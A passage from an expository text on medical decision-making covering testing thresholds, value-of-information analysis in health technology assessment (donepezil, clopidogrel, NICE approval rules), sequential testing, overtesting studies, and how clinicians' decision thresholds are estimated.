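The last column reaches zero at 3.0% and 44.1%, the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. Pauker and Kassirer's middle zone is the range of probabilities in which the value of the test's information outweighs the drawbacks of testing.

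The test is worth 70% as much as perfect information at the action threshold, but 48% as much at a probability of 5% and 41% at 30%. At probabilities even further from the threshold, the test is worth nothing, although perfect information would still be worth something.

### From business decisions to medical research

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School set out these calculations in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, brought them to a wider audience in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Claude Shannon's theory of information measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. Howard objected that this measure can't determine what the message is worth, because it leaves out the consequences of being wrong.

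In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' bids. If we take his unit to be $1 million, the company's costs are equally likely to be anything up to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything up to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, for an average profit of about $281,000. Learning its own costs first would add $10,000 to this average, and learning the lowest rival bid would add $281,000. Learning both would add $302,000, more than the two separate values combined, because the company can use each fact better when it knows the other.

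The health economist Karl Claxton applied this reasoning to medical research. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) argued that health services should stop using significance tests to decide whether to adopt a treatment. It argued that they should use whichever treatment has the higher expected value for now, however uncertain the estimate, and decide separately whether more evidence would be worth gathering. Significance tests can't settle either decision, because they ignore how much patients lose if the decision is wrong, how many patients there are and what a study would cost.

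Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian value-of-information analysis*, assessed donepezil, then a new drug for Alzheimer's disease. They simulated patients over about four years and valued a year of healthy life, or quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), at $50,000. The drug was worth $1,220 more per patient than it cost, with a standard deviation of $2,168, and had a 68% chance of being worth its cost. This result is not statistically significant by the usual standard, so a health service that required significance would withhold the drug. Withholding it from the roughly 872,000 Americans who might have taken it would lose $1,064 million in net benefit.

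The same figures show what research would be worth. If the uncertainty about the average gain follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, then

Expected value of perfect information = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. This gives about $389 per patient, or $339 million for all of them. A study pays its cost once, and doctors can then use the result for every patient. For a disease with 1,000 patients, the same estimate with the same p-value would make perfect information worth $389,000, which is less than most trials cost.

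A value of $339 million doesn't justify just any trial. A real study removes only part of the uncertainty, and its value comes from the same formula with s multiplied by the square root of the share of the variance that it removes:

| Share of the variance removed | Value for all patients |
|---|---|
| 10% | $9 million |
| 50% | $162 million |
| 90% | $306 million |
| 100% | $339 million |

A small study is worth very little because it would rarely move the estimate far enough to change the decision. The best trial size is the one at which adding another participant is worth as much as it costs.

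Claxton and colleagues also estimated which facts were worth learning. Their estimate of the drug's effect came from a trial that followed patients for 24 weeks, and the simulation relied on 13 clinicians' guesses about how long the drug would keep working. Resolving the uncertainty about how long it works was worth $270 million, compared with $84 million for a better estimate of its effect in the first 24 weeks, so a new trial should follow patients for longer. These figures are approximate because they were calculated by fixing each quantity at its average and measuring how much the total value of information fell. An exact calculation would average over all the values the quantity might take.

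Critics have long objected that the consequences of a medical decision are too uncertain to quantify. Claxton and colleagues reply that ignoring the unknowns is also a judgment. Assuming that donepezil stops working after 24 weeks, for example, is no better supported by evidence than the clinicians' guesses. This reply is persuasive, but the calculation gives value only to resolving uncertainties that the analyst has included in the model. If nobody thought to include a rare side effect, research on it will appear to be worth nothing.

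A second objection is that a health service can always wait. A statistician's blog post, *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, repeats Claxton's premise that the decision can't be deferred, but ends by noting that decision-makers may keep their money until there is more evidence. While they wait, however, patients stay on the current treatment and lose any benefit a better one would have given them. Claxton's argument also excludes cases with large unrecoverable costs, and it works best when the choice of treatment doesn't affect what anyone can learn later.

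### Delay and reversal

Eckermann and Willan (2007), in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, compared three options for a treatment that looks worthwhile but might not be. A health service can adopt it without further study, adopt it and run a trial, or delay adoption and run a trial.

Suppose a new treatment has an 80% chance of gaining each patient 1 unit and a 20% chance of costing each patient 2, so that it gains 0.4 on average. A thousand patients a year will need it for ten years, and a two-year trial costing 200 units would settle the question. If the health service can withdraw the treatment at no cost, the average results are:

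| Choice | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 to 10 | Trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt without a trial | 800 | 3,200 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Adopt and run a trial | 800 | 6,400 | −200 | 7,000 |
| Delay and run a trial | 0 | 6,400 | −200 | 6,200 |

Adopting the treatment while the trial runs is best here because patients benefit in the first two years. Delay becomes better if withdrawal costs more than 4,000 units, perhaps because hospitals have bought equipment or retrained staff. The chance of having to withdraw the treatment is one in five, so the expected cost of withdrawal would then exceed the 800 units lost by delaying. If withdrawal costs more than 16,000 units, the health service would keep even a harmful treatment, and a trial after adoption would be useless.

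*The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) states the general rule for an irreversible decision. Delay is better than adoption if the information is worth more than the cost of the trial plus the benefit patients miss while they wait. In the paper's example, the information is worth 3,200 units, the trial costs 200 and the missed benefit is 800. Each extra year adds 400 units to the missed benefit and takes 400 from the value of the information, so it would be better to adopt at once if the trial took more than about four years and nine months.

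Eckermann and Willan point out that a larger trial can also take longer to recruit, which leaves fewer patients to benefit from its result. Allowing for this delay makes the best trial smaller, and sometimes makes it better not to run one.

### Approve, refuse or ask for research

In Britain, NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. Its 2008 methods guide required analysts to quantify the uncertainty in their estimates and recommended calculating the value of information, according to *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, the University of York's account of the influence of its own research.

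NICE can approve a treatment, refuse it, approve it while research continues, or allow it only for patients in a study. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies*, worked out when each is appropriate. Their main concern was that approving a treatment can prevent the research that would justify the approval. Once every patient is entitled to a drug, doctors tend to consider it unethical to withhold it from some of them in a trial, and the manufacturer has little reason to pay for a trial that might go badly.

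If approval commits no significant irrecoverable costs, their rules come down to this:

| Good value on present evidence? | Research worth its cost? | When is the research possible? | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | After approval | Approve with research |
| Yes | Yes | Only before approval | Approve, or only in research |
| No | No | | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Before approval | Only in research |
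| No | Yes | Only after approval | Approve with research, or refuse |

The third and sixth rows also require comparing the patients who need treatment now with those who will need it later. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies with, without, or only in research*, list knowledge that may come only from widespread use, as in the last row, such as rare or late side effects, improvements that doctors make with practice, and which patients benefit most. A health service might therefore approve a treatment that looks like poor value in order to learn from its use, if the knowledge is worth more than the health lost in the meantime.

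Claxton and colleagues observe that under approval with research, NICE has no credible way to make a manufacturer carry out the promised study, since it would seem unethical to take an approved treatment away from patients only because the study wasn't done. A manufacturer who still needs approval has a much stronger incentive to do the study.

### Clopidogrel

In 2004 NICE recommended up to 12 months of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, for certain patients with unstable angina or a mild heart attack who were already taking aspirin. Claxton and colleagues reconstructed that decision in a 2012 report, using the evidence available at the time. Twelve months of treatment added about £625 to a patient's lifetime costs and gained 0.060 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). If the NHS could have gained one QALY elsewhere for £20,000, the extra spending cost other patients 0.031 QALYs,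 leaving a net gain of about 0.03.

Twelve months of treatment had a 52% chance of being the best choice, six months an 18% chance, and aspirin alone a 20% chance. Over ten years of patients, perfect information would have been worth 5,194 QALYs, or £104 million. Of this, £89 million came from uncertainty about the drug's effect on deaths. The best estimate was that it reduced deaths by about 7%, but if it saved no lives, aspirin alone would have been better. Finding out would probably have taken a randomized trial, which approval would have made very difficult to run.

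The choice was therefore between approving the drug and restricting it to a trial. The reconstruction allows for a fall in price after seven years, when the patent was due to expire. Compared with approving the drug outright, the other policies would have gained or lost these numbers of QALYs:

| Policy | Trial reports after 2 years | Trial reports after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Only in research | +1,293 | −4,700 |
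| Approve with research, if a trial were possible | +2,808 | +175 |
| Refuse | −8,527 | −8,527 |

Restricting the drug would have been worthwhile only if the trial reported within three years. It would not have been worthwhile for a trial certain to report in four years, or for a one-year trial with only a 50% chance of reporting. Claxton and colleagues conclude that approval was the better choice, even though more evidence would have been worth far more than the £10 million they allowed for a trial.

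Their study of omalizumab, an asthma drug that NICE refused for children aged 6 to 11 in 2010, shows the opposite extreme. At about £94,000 per QALY, the drug had no chance of being good value at the £20,000 threshold in the simulation, so further research was worth nothing. Similarly, no test result could change the decision for a patient with a 2% probability of disease in the shared example.

### Costs that cannot be recovered

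Enhanced external counterpulsation treats chronic angina by squeezing the legs with inflatable cuffs. Claxton and colleagues estimated that it cost £19,391 per QALY, just under the £20,000 limit, but had only a 43% chance of being good value. The average estimate was still favorable because the benefits would be large if they lasted.

Perfect information would be worth 9,287 QALYs. Multiplying the 57% chance of error by the average gain to the population, 1,405 QALYs, gives only about 800, because large possible gains and losses mostly cancel out in the average. The value of information depends on how much patients would lose in the cases where approval was wrong.

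About a fifth of the cost was for machines that last ten years. If NICE approved the treatment and later withdrew it, the NHS couldn't recover what it had spent on the machines. Treating a patient also brings costs early and benefits late, so it would take 14 years to pay for itself.

Waiting does less harm to these patients than to those who needed clopidogrel, because many people with chronic angina can still be treated three years later, unlike someone having a heart attack. If trial results arrived after three years, restricting counterpulsation to research would gain 6,191 QALYs more than approving it outright, while approving it during the trial would gain 2,577 more. Restriction would be better than approval with research as long as the results arrived within nine years, even though the treatment looked like good value on average and even if approval didn't hinder the trial.

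## Repeated testing, overtesting and indefinite deferral

Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds are for a doctor who will test once and then decide. A doctor with an unconvincing result can often test again. This may prevent a wrong decision, but it also lets the doctor keep testing without ever deciding.

### A sequence of tests

Suppose a patient with a 10% probability of disease takes the example test, whose middle zone runs from 3.0% to 44.1%. Suppose also that each repeat makes its errors independently of earlier ones, so sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 80%. A negative first result lowers the probability to 1.4%, and the patient goes home. A positive first result raises it to 33%, which is still in the middle zone.

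| Results so far | Probability of disease | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 33% | Test again |
| Positive, positive | 69% | Treat |
| Positive, negative | 6% | Test again |
| Positive, negative, negative | 0.8% | Send home |
| Positive, negative, positive | 22% | Test again |
| Positive, negative, positive, negative | 3.4% | Test again |

Each pair of one positive and one negative result lowers the probability only slightly, so a patient whose results keep alternating doesn't leave the zone until the sixth test, when the probability is 1.9%. Few patients need that many tests. Of 1,000 patients who start at 10%, 270 need a second test, 153 a third and 37 a fourth.

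### Wald's sequential test

The table is a small case of the procedure that Wald published in 1945. To decide which of two hypotheses is true, an investigator chooses a lower and an upper boundary before she starts. After each observation she calculates the likelihood ratio of the second hypothesis to the first, using all the results so far. She accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio falls to the lower boundary, accepts the second if it rises to the upper one, and otherwise takes another observation.

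For the patient at 10%, whose odds of disease are 1 to 9, the two thresholds correspond to likelihood ratios of 0.28 and 7.1. Each positive result multiplies the ratio by 4.5 and each negative one divides it by 8. With these thresholds, the chance of treating a healthy patient is at most 1/7.1, or 14%, and the chance of sending a sick one home is at most 28%.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, proves that the procedure ends with probability one. In the example, two negative results in a row end the testing wherever in the zone the patient was, because they divide the ratio by 64 and the upper boundary is only 25 times the lower one. A healthy patient has a 64% chance of two negatives in any pair of tests, so the chance of still being undecided after ten tests is at most 0.36⁵, or about 0.6%, and it keeps shrinking with further tests. The same reasoning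 applies to sick patients, for whom three positives in a row are enough.

In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever of its two hypotheses is true. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, it saves 50% or more of the observations that a fixed-length test needs in many cases. The proof covers only those two hypotheses. If the truth lies between them, the sequential test can take longer on average than the fixed one. For example, a patient might have an early form of the disease that the diagnostic test detects 58% of the time. Positive and negative results would then cancel out on average, and the likelihood ratio would stay between the boundaries until a chance run of results moved it past one of them.

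### Why the option of another test widens the zone

The thresholds of 3.0% and 44.1% are right only for the last test a doctor can do. If a second test is available, the testing zone for the first runs from 1.4% to 79%. With no limit on the number of independent tests, it runs from about 1% to about 89%.

At the lower end, the doctor can now check a positive result before treating. A single test is useless to a patient with a 2% probability of disease, but two positives raise that probability to 29%. If a doctor tests 1,000 such patients, retests the 214 who are positive and treats those who are positive twice, she treats 16 sick people and 39 healthy ones, and gains about 46 units after deducting for all the tests. At the upper end, she can check a negative result before withholding treatment. A patient at 60% who tests negative still has a 16% probability of disease, which is too high for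 the doctor to send them home, but a second negative lowers it to 2.3%.

The patient with two positive results, at 69%, is therefore better off with a third test than with immediate treatment, but the gain is only about 0.13 units, or four days of healthy life.

QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* shows that if a single observation isn't worth its cost at any probability, a series of observations isn't either. In its example, one observation is never worth its cost if that cost is 0.63 units or more.

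### Tests that repeat each other's errors

The proof that testing ends assumes independent observations, and repeats of a medical test often aren't independent. A patient may have a harmless antibody that reacts like the one the test is meant to detect, which will cause a false positive each time the test is repeated.

In the extreme case, every repeat gives the same result as the first test. The patient who tested positive once stays at 33% however many positives follow. A repeat then has no value, and since 33% is above the treatment threshold of 10%, the doctor should treat. But a doctor who only checks whether 33% lies between 3.0% and 44.1% will keep ordering the test. Treatment has an average benefit of 2.33 units, and 47 repeats would use up that benefit.

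A doctor who treats each repeat as new evidence makes the opposite mistake. She believes the probability is 69% after the second positive and 91% after the third, when it is still 33%.

Most repeat tests fall in between. Suppose that among patients who have already tested positive, a second test is positive in 95% of the sick but negative in only 30% of the healthy. A second positive raises the probability of disease from 33% to just 40%, and the test has no net benefit. Calculating the thresholds for a second test therefore requires its sensitivity and specificity among people with the first result, which studies seldom report. A different kind of test, such as a biopsy after a scan, is usually a better choice than a repeat because it is less likely to fail for the same reason.

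### Overtesting and undertesting for heart attack

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) compares doctors' testing with patients' actual risk, using 246,265 emergency room visits by 129,859 patients to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or a cardiac catheterization, the definitive test for a blocked artery, after 2.9% of the visits. Of the patients tested, 14.6% went on to have a stent or bypass surgery, the study's definition of a positive result.

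The researchers trained a machine-learning model on some of the patients to predict that result from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, then applied it to patients not used in training. Among tested patients, 1% of tests were positive in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk and 55% in the tenth with the highest.

Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which many health economists would accept. In the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients, however, it cost $1,352,466. At a limit of $150,000 per year of life saved, the hospital should have dropped 62% of its tests.

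Undertesting is harder to establish, because nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been. The model's predictions alone implied ten times as many positive tests as doctors found, which is implausible. Doctors had information that the model lacked, such as electrocardiograms, and adding these to the model lowered the predicted risk of almost every patient who had one. The researchers therefore looked at what happened to untested patients in the next 30 days. Widely used clinical rules call for considering a test when the chance of a serious cardiac event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients but 8.3% in the two highest-risk groups, which made up about 1% of untested patients.

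Some of the high-risk patients hadn't had an electrocardiogram, which doctors give to anyone they suspect of heart trouble, and 4.3% of these patients had a serious event. This suggests that doctors had missed the risk, rather than recognizing it and deciding that the patients were too frail for treatment.

The researchers also compared shifts, because some triage teams send more patients for testing than others and patients don't choose their team. More testing made no difference to patients on average. But among the highest-risk patients, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year than those on the lowest-testing shifts, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points.

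That effect looks too large for the difference in testing. By one measure in the paper, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of high-risk patients and the lowest 16.8%, and three extra tests per hundred patients could hardly prevent two or three deaths. Mullainathan and Obermeyer note that this measure misses part of the variation between shifts, and a second estimate gives a wider gap. Better teams on the high-testing shifts may also have prevented deaths in other ways. The finding that some high-risk patients should have been tested is more certain than the estimate of how many lives testing them would save.

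The same pattern appeared in 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients. By the study's criteria, 52.6% of the tests were wasteful, and the number of untested patients who needed a test was at least 17.9% of the number tested.

Being paid per test can explain why doctors test too much, but not why the same doctors also miss high-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors misjudge p. A model with 49 variables best matched doctors' decisions, while the best predictor of actual risk used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. This differs from the undertesting bias that Mungan found in the formulas, and a hospital can't fix it by moving a threshold. On shifts with less testing, doctors did fewer useless tests but also missed more of the patients who needed one.

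The study also shows the drawbacks of an extra round of testing. A stress test is cheaper and safer than catheterization, and a negative result can make catheterization unnecessary. After a positive result, the patient still needs catheterization and has lost time during a possible heart attack. The researchers calculate that the hospital would have done better without stress tests.

### Why doctors and patients want more tests

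*Why clinicians overtest* (Lam, Pickles and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 65 articles. Fear of being sued appeared in 34 of them, pressure from patients in 29, gaps in knowledge in 25 and discomfort with uncertainty in 24. These counts show how often researchers have asked about each factor, and some of the studies found that fear of being sued mattered little. In one survey cited in the review, 97% of American emergency physicians admitted ordering scans they thought unnecessary.

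One of the causes in the review is self-reinforcing. When doctors forget how rare a disease is, they read too much into a positive result and order more tests to follow it up.

Tests can also turn up something that nobody was looking for, and the follow-up can lead to further tests and treatment. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) call this a cascade in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings*. *The rise of commodity care* reports that up to 32% of whole-body MRI scans of people without symptoms show an incidental finding, while fewer than 2% detect a tumor. In *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population*, radiologists recommended follow-up for 36 people. Fifteen are known to have had it, and three of those 15 needed surgery. The costs came to 44,988 Swiss francs, or 197 for every person scanned, and one patient with a liver lesion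 accounted for 35,208 francs of the total.

These harms belong in T because the test's error rates for the disease in question don't include them. Adding them raises T, which narrows the middle zone. A cascade can also help patients, as it may have helped some of the three who had surgery, and any such benefit should be subtracted from T.

Many patients would accept the cascade. Rozbroj, Hoo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Most Australians Consider It Valuable to Find Harmless Abnormalities*, told 655 adults that tests sometimes find abnormalities that would never cause harm or symptoms. Of these adults, 56% considered it valuable to find such abnormalities, 24% were ambivalent and 20% considered it harmful. Even among people who thought that doctors commonly treat them unnecessarily, 53% saw value in finding them. The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements and counted only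 people who explained their answer in writing, so the shares in the whole population could be different.

Some of these answers aren't mistakes, even though the formulas give no value to a result that can't change any decision. If a patient sleeps better for knowing, that is a benefit, and a doctor can subtract it from T. But many respondents wanted to find and monitor the abnormality because they didn't believe it was harmless. They disagreed about the facts, and counting their preference as a benefit of the test would build their error into the calculation.

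### Limits, dates, defaults and charges

Limiting the number of rounds prevents endless testing. In the shared example, a patient with a 10% probability of disease gains 0.58 units on average from one test, 0.63 from up to two, 0.67 from up to three and about 0.72 with no limit. Knowing for certain whether the patient has the disease would be worth 0.90. A limit of two or three tests therefore loses little when the tests are independent, and prevents most of the waste when they aren't.

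The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* work through a case in which each observation either settles the question or gives no information. If it is worth paying for one observation, the best plan is to continue until the question is settled, and any limit on the number of observations lowers the expected value. But without a limit, the cost of a particular investigation is unbounded. An organization that could not survive a very long investigation has a good reason to set a limit despite the lower expected value.

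When the main drawback of further testing is delay, a fixed decision date works better than a limit on the number of rounds. Claxton and colleagues calculated that restricting clopidogrel to a trial was worthwhile only if the trial reported within three years, which amounts to a deadline. A decision-maker who keeps to the date may have to ignore evidence that is about to arrive, but extending it whenever evidence is on its way removes the deadline.

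A date also needs a default, a choice that takes effect if nobody has decided by then. For a single patient, the best default is to treat if the probability of disease on the evidence so far is above the action threshold, and not to treat if it is below. Defaulting to no treatment loses 2.33 units on average for a patient at 33%, and defaulting to treatment loses 0.41 for a patient at 6%. An institution usually has to fix one default for many cases before it knows their probabilities, so the default will be wrong for some of them.

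The default also affects how hard people work to produce the evidence. If a product goes on sale when the deadline passes, its maker gains by supplying the results late. If it stays off the market, the maker has a strong reason to hurry, but opponents of the product gain by raising new questions. The default should therefore go against whoever controls the evidence, unless wrongly deciding against them would do much more harm than wrongly deciding in their favor.

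The last remedy is to count the harm of waiting as part of the harm of each test. Suppose a sick patient loses a tenth of the benefit of treatment with each round of testing, because the disease advances. The testing threshold rises only from 3.0% to 3.3%, but the test-treatment threshold falls from 44% to 30%, so the patient with a 33% probability of disease should now have treatment at once.

The charge for each observation has to match its real cost. In QuantEcon's example, a wrong decision costs 25 and each observation costs 1.25. The decision-maker takes 3.34 observations on average, and the total expected loss is 7.56. Doubling the charge to 2.5 cuts the average to 1.49 observations and raises the expected loss to 10.42. If the real cost is still 1.25 and the rest is a penalty meant to speed up the decision, the true expected loss is 8.56, which is 13% higher than with no penalty. The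 penalty does reduce the true loss when the decision-maker would otherwise ignore delay altogether.

### Whether deferral is neutral

*Sequential Decisions* proves that if waiting causes no loss, it is always better to wait for free evidence that might change the choice. It sums this up as "Never decide today what you might postpone until tomorrow". The theorem seems to support people who postpone a decision, who often describe themselves as not having taken one yet. But the same notes list losses from delay among the things that a decision-maker has to count.

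While a doctor waits for a result, the patient is either receiving treatment or not. Leaving a patient untreated for a month of tests has the same effect on the disease as deciding not to treat for a month. The delay does little harm to a patient at 6%, who would go untreated anyway if no test were available. A patient at 33% goes a month without treatment that the evidence favours. Similarly, an AI developer that evaluates a model further has to either withhold it or leave it available in the meantime.

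Deferral can also look neutral because the people it harms are hard to see. A needless test leaves a bill and sometimes an injury, but the high-risk patients in the emergency-room study went home without a test result. The hospital would have had no reason to count their cases as errors if researchers hadn't traced what happened to them.

A doctor can often reduce the harm from waiting by starting treatment while the test is under way and stopping it if the result is negative. Doctors do this with antibiotics when a serious infection is likely and the laboratory needs two days to grow a culture. For a patient above the treatment threshold, this is better than waiting untreated as long as a short course does less harm than the delay. It doesn't work for surgery, or for anything else that can't be undone.

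## The thresholds clinicians use

Pauker and Kassirer's formulas give the thresholds a doctor should use once B, H and T are known. Few doctors have put numbers on those three quantities, but they decide every day whom to test and whom to treat. Researchers have estimated the thresholds behind these decisions in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the method.

### Asking directly

The simplest way to find doctors' thresholds is to ask for them, or for the two harms that determine them. Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, interviewed 242 mostly young physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients who might have tuberculosis although a microscope had found no bacteria in their sputum. On a ten-point scale, the median physician scored the harm of leaving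 a sick patient untreated at 9 and the harm of treating a healthy one at 3. This 3-to-1 ratio gives a treatment threshold of 25%.

The same physicians estimated how often untreated tuberculosis and its treatment kill or disable people. Harms calculated from those estimates gave a ratio of 33 and a threshold of 2.9%, while published death and illness rates gave a ratio of 16 and a threshold of 5.9%. The physicians had overestimated deaths from treatment about eightfold, at 0.7% instead of 0.09%. That should have made them more reluctant to treat, but the threshold calculated from their estimates was still far below 25%. The gap was wider in Rwanda, where clinicians gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5%, against 2.7% from published rates, according to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*.

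The scale probably explains part of the gap. If the lowest score is 1 and the highest is 10, no physician can express a ratio above 10, so the threshold can't fall below 9%. A physician who believed that missing tuberculosis was 33 times as bad as treating it needlessly could not express this except by scoring the needless treatment at zero. Regret may explain some of the rest. *How do physicians decide to treat* tested the threshold model against the decisions of 41 physicians.

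Asking physicians directly for a percentage also has problems. A small survey by Ludemann found that physicians would rule out a streptococcal sore throat at a probability below 19.9% and treat it above 72.9%. Ludemann warns that the answers clustered on round numbers and that some physicians may have misunderstood the questions.

### Vignettes and past decisions

Doctors may find it easier to decide about a patient than to name a percentage. In a vignette study, researchers describe imaginary patients with different probabilities of disease, ask what the doctor would do, and look for the probability at which decisions change. Cai, Ebell and Russo (2022), in *A Quantitative Study of the Decision Threshold*, used seven patients with sore throats and told 117 American clinicians the probability that each had infectious mononucleosis. At 1%, 93% of the clinicians would not order a test. At 25%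 and 30%, fewer than 1% would leave the patient untested. The researchers fitted a curve to the decisions in between:

ln[q / (1 − q)] = c + kx

Here x is the probability of disease, q is the share of clinicians who would test, and c and k are constants estimated from the answers. The left side is zero when half the clinicians would test, so the testing threshold is −c/k, which came to 9.5%.

That number describes a group, so a threshold of 30% could mean that every doctor switches at about 30%, or that half switch at 10% and half at 50%. The steepness of the curve gives some indication of which is true.

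Researchers can also infer thresholds from real decisions, by estimating each patient's risk from medical records and checking which patients doctors tested. This avoids relying on hypothetical patients, but doctors know things that the records leave out. The decisions also may not fit any single threshold. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's emergency-room study, doctors tested some patients at very low risk and did not test others at much higher risk.

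### Weighing harms in a group

In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) adapted a technique that social scientists use to reach agreement in groups. The participants were postgraduate students, nearly all medical doctors. Each group listed the harms of acting needlessly and the harms of failing to act, and reworded them so that none overlapped. The participants then rated the importance of each harm, discussed the ratings and divided 100 points among the harms. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of acting needlessly. This is H/(H + B), because the harm of failing to act is the benefit the patient has missed.

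Four groups considered whether to give a patient the longer and more toxic treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Two considered whether to switch an HIV patient to second-line drugs without measuring the amount of virus in their blood, and one considered whether to isolate a person who might have COVID-19 early in the pandemic. The table also gives the share of the listed harms that came from acting needlessly, calculated from the paper's numbers.

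| Session | Harms of acting needlessly | Harms of failing to act | Needless-action share of the list | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, in person | 9 | 5 | 64% | 51% |
| Tuberculosis, in person | 5 | 3 | 63% | 50% |
| Tuberculosis, online | 7 | 4 | 64% | 52% |
| Tuberculosis, online | 7 | 4 | 64% | 53% |
| HIV, in person | 4 | 7 | 36% | 24% |
| HIV, online | 7 | 6 | 54% | 42% |
| COVID-19, in person | 5 | 3 | 63% | 43% |

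In every session but the last, the threshold is 10 to 14 points below the share of listed harms that come from acting needlessly. The agreement among the tuberculosis groups is therefore less reassuring, because their lists had almost the same proportions. The HIV groups answered the same question and ended 18 points apart, and one listed four harms of switching needlessly while the other listed seven. People may simply list more harms for the mistake they fear more, which would be a good reason for the list and the threshold to agree. But Jacobs and colleagues also suspect that a facilitator who had suggested more harms of needless switching would have raised the threshold. Giving every group the same list would show how much of the difference remains.

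All participants said they would accept their group's threshold as policy, including those who had weighed the harms quite differently. Vignettes gave lower thresholds for the same decisions, 36% for tuberculosis and 24% for COVID-19. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that doctors in a discussion give more weight to the principle of doing no harm. They also warn that vignettes may just reproduce the threshold from a guideline that doctors already follow.

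### What the vignette studies found

Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, presented 200 American and Swiss clinicians with patients who might have one of five common conditions, and varied the probability of disease at random. The clinicians could rule the disease out, order tests or treat it as present. Overlapping teams ran two later studies. De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, asked 287 general practitioners in the same two countries online about appendicitis and sore throat. Cai, Ebell and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, asked 202 American clinicians about patients consulting them remotely.

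These studies call the upper threshold the treatment threshold. Because a test or examination was available, it corresponds to the test-treatment threshold.

| Condition | Clinicians | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza (2015) | US | 4.5% | 55% |
| Influenza (2015) | Swiss | 32% | 68% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (2015) | US | 3.8% | 76% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (2015) | Swiss | 0.7% | 58% |
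| Appendicitis (2020) | US | 48% | 74% |
| Appendicitis (2020) | Swiss | 54% | 68% |
| Streptococcal sore throat (2020) | US | 16% | 61% |
| Streptococcal sore throat (2020) | Swiss | 17% | 100% |
| Influenza, remote consultation (2022) | US | 24% | 63% |

Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, as in a heart attack. A correction to the 2015 paper replaces a graph that showed urinary infection instead of influenza, and mentions no change to the thresholds.

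Swiss doctors had higher thresholds than American doctors for testing and treating influenza but lower ones for heart trouble, so they weren't more cautious in general. Only the differences in the influenza testing threshold and the coronary test-treatment threshold were statistically significant, and the other two could easily be chance. The researchers couldn't interpret the results from the vignettes on blood clots and urinary infections, and they blame the wording.

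The appendicitis thresholds are too high to take literally. De Alencastro and colleagues took each patient's probability of appendicitis from studies of hospital patients, who are more likely to have it than people visiting a general practitioner. They gave even patients with the mildest symptoms a probability of up to 39%, and they acknowledge that using hospital data inflated the testing threshold.

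The Swiss threshold of 100% for sore throat means that Swiss doctors would test first however likely the infection was. In Pauker and Kassirer's formula, the threshold reaches 100% only if the test has no downside and never misses a case, or if testing is a benefit in itself. De Alencastro and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that Swiss doctors learn from guidelines that recommend a rapid test even when infection is very likely. In that case the doctors' answers reflect a rule and are little evidence of how they weigh benefit and harm.

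For remote consultations, clinicians chose between reassuring the patient, asking her to come to the office and prescribing treatment by phone. They then learned the patient's probability of influenza from a prediction rule combined with the result of a home test, and decided again. The thresholds hardly changed, at 26% and 59%, but 52% of the decisions did, and the share of patients whom clinicians asked to come in fell from 41% to 20%. The threshold model predicts this, because new information should change the patient's probability but not the thresholds.

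### Wrong probabilities

Two doctors who treat the same patient differently may disagree about the probability of disease or about how high it has to be before they act. *A system dynamics model of clinical decision thresholds* makes this distinction for referrals. It matters because better information can correct a wrong probability but can't settle a disagreement about the threshold that comes from different values.

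Doctors' estimates of the probability of disease are often badly wrong. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave 553 American primary care practitioners descriptions of patients. They compared the practitioners' estimates with ranges that an expert panel drew from published evidence. The table shows the median estimates, with the evidence-based figures in brackets.

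| Condition | Before testing | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

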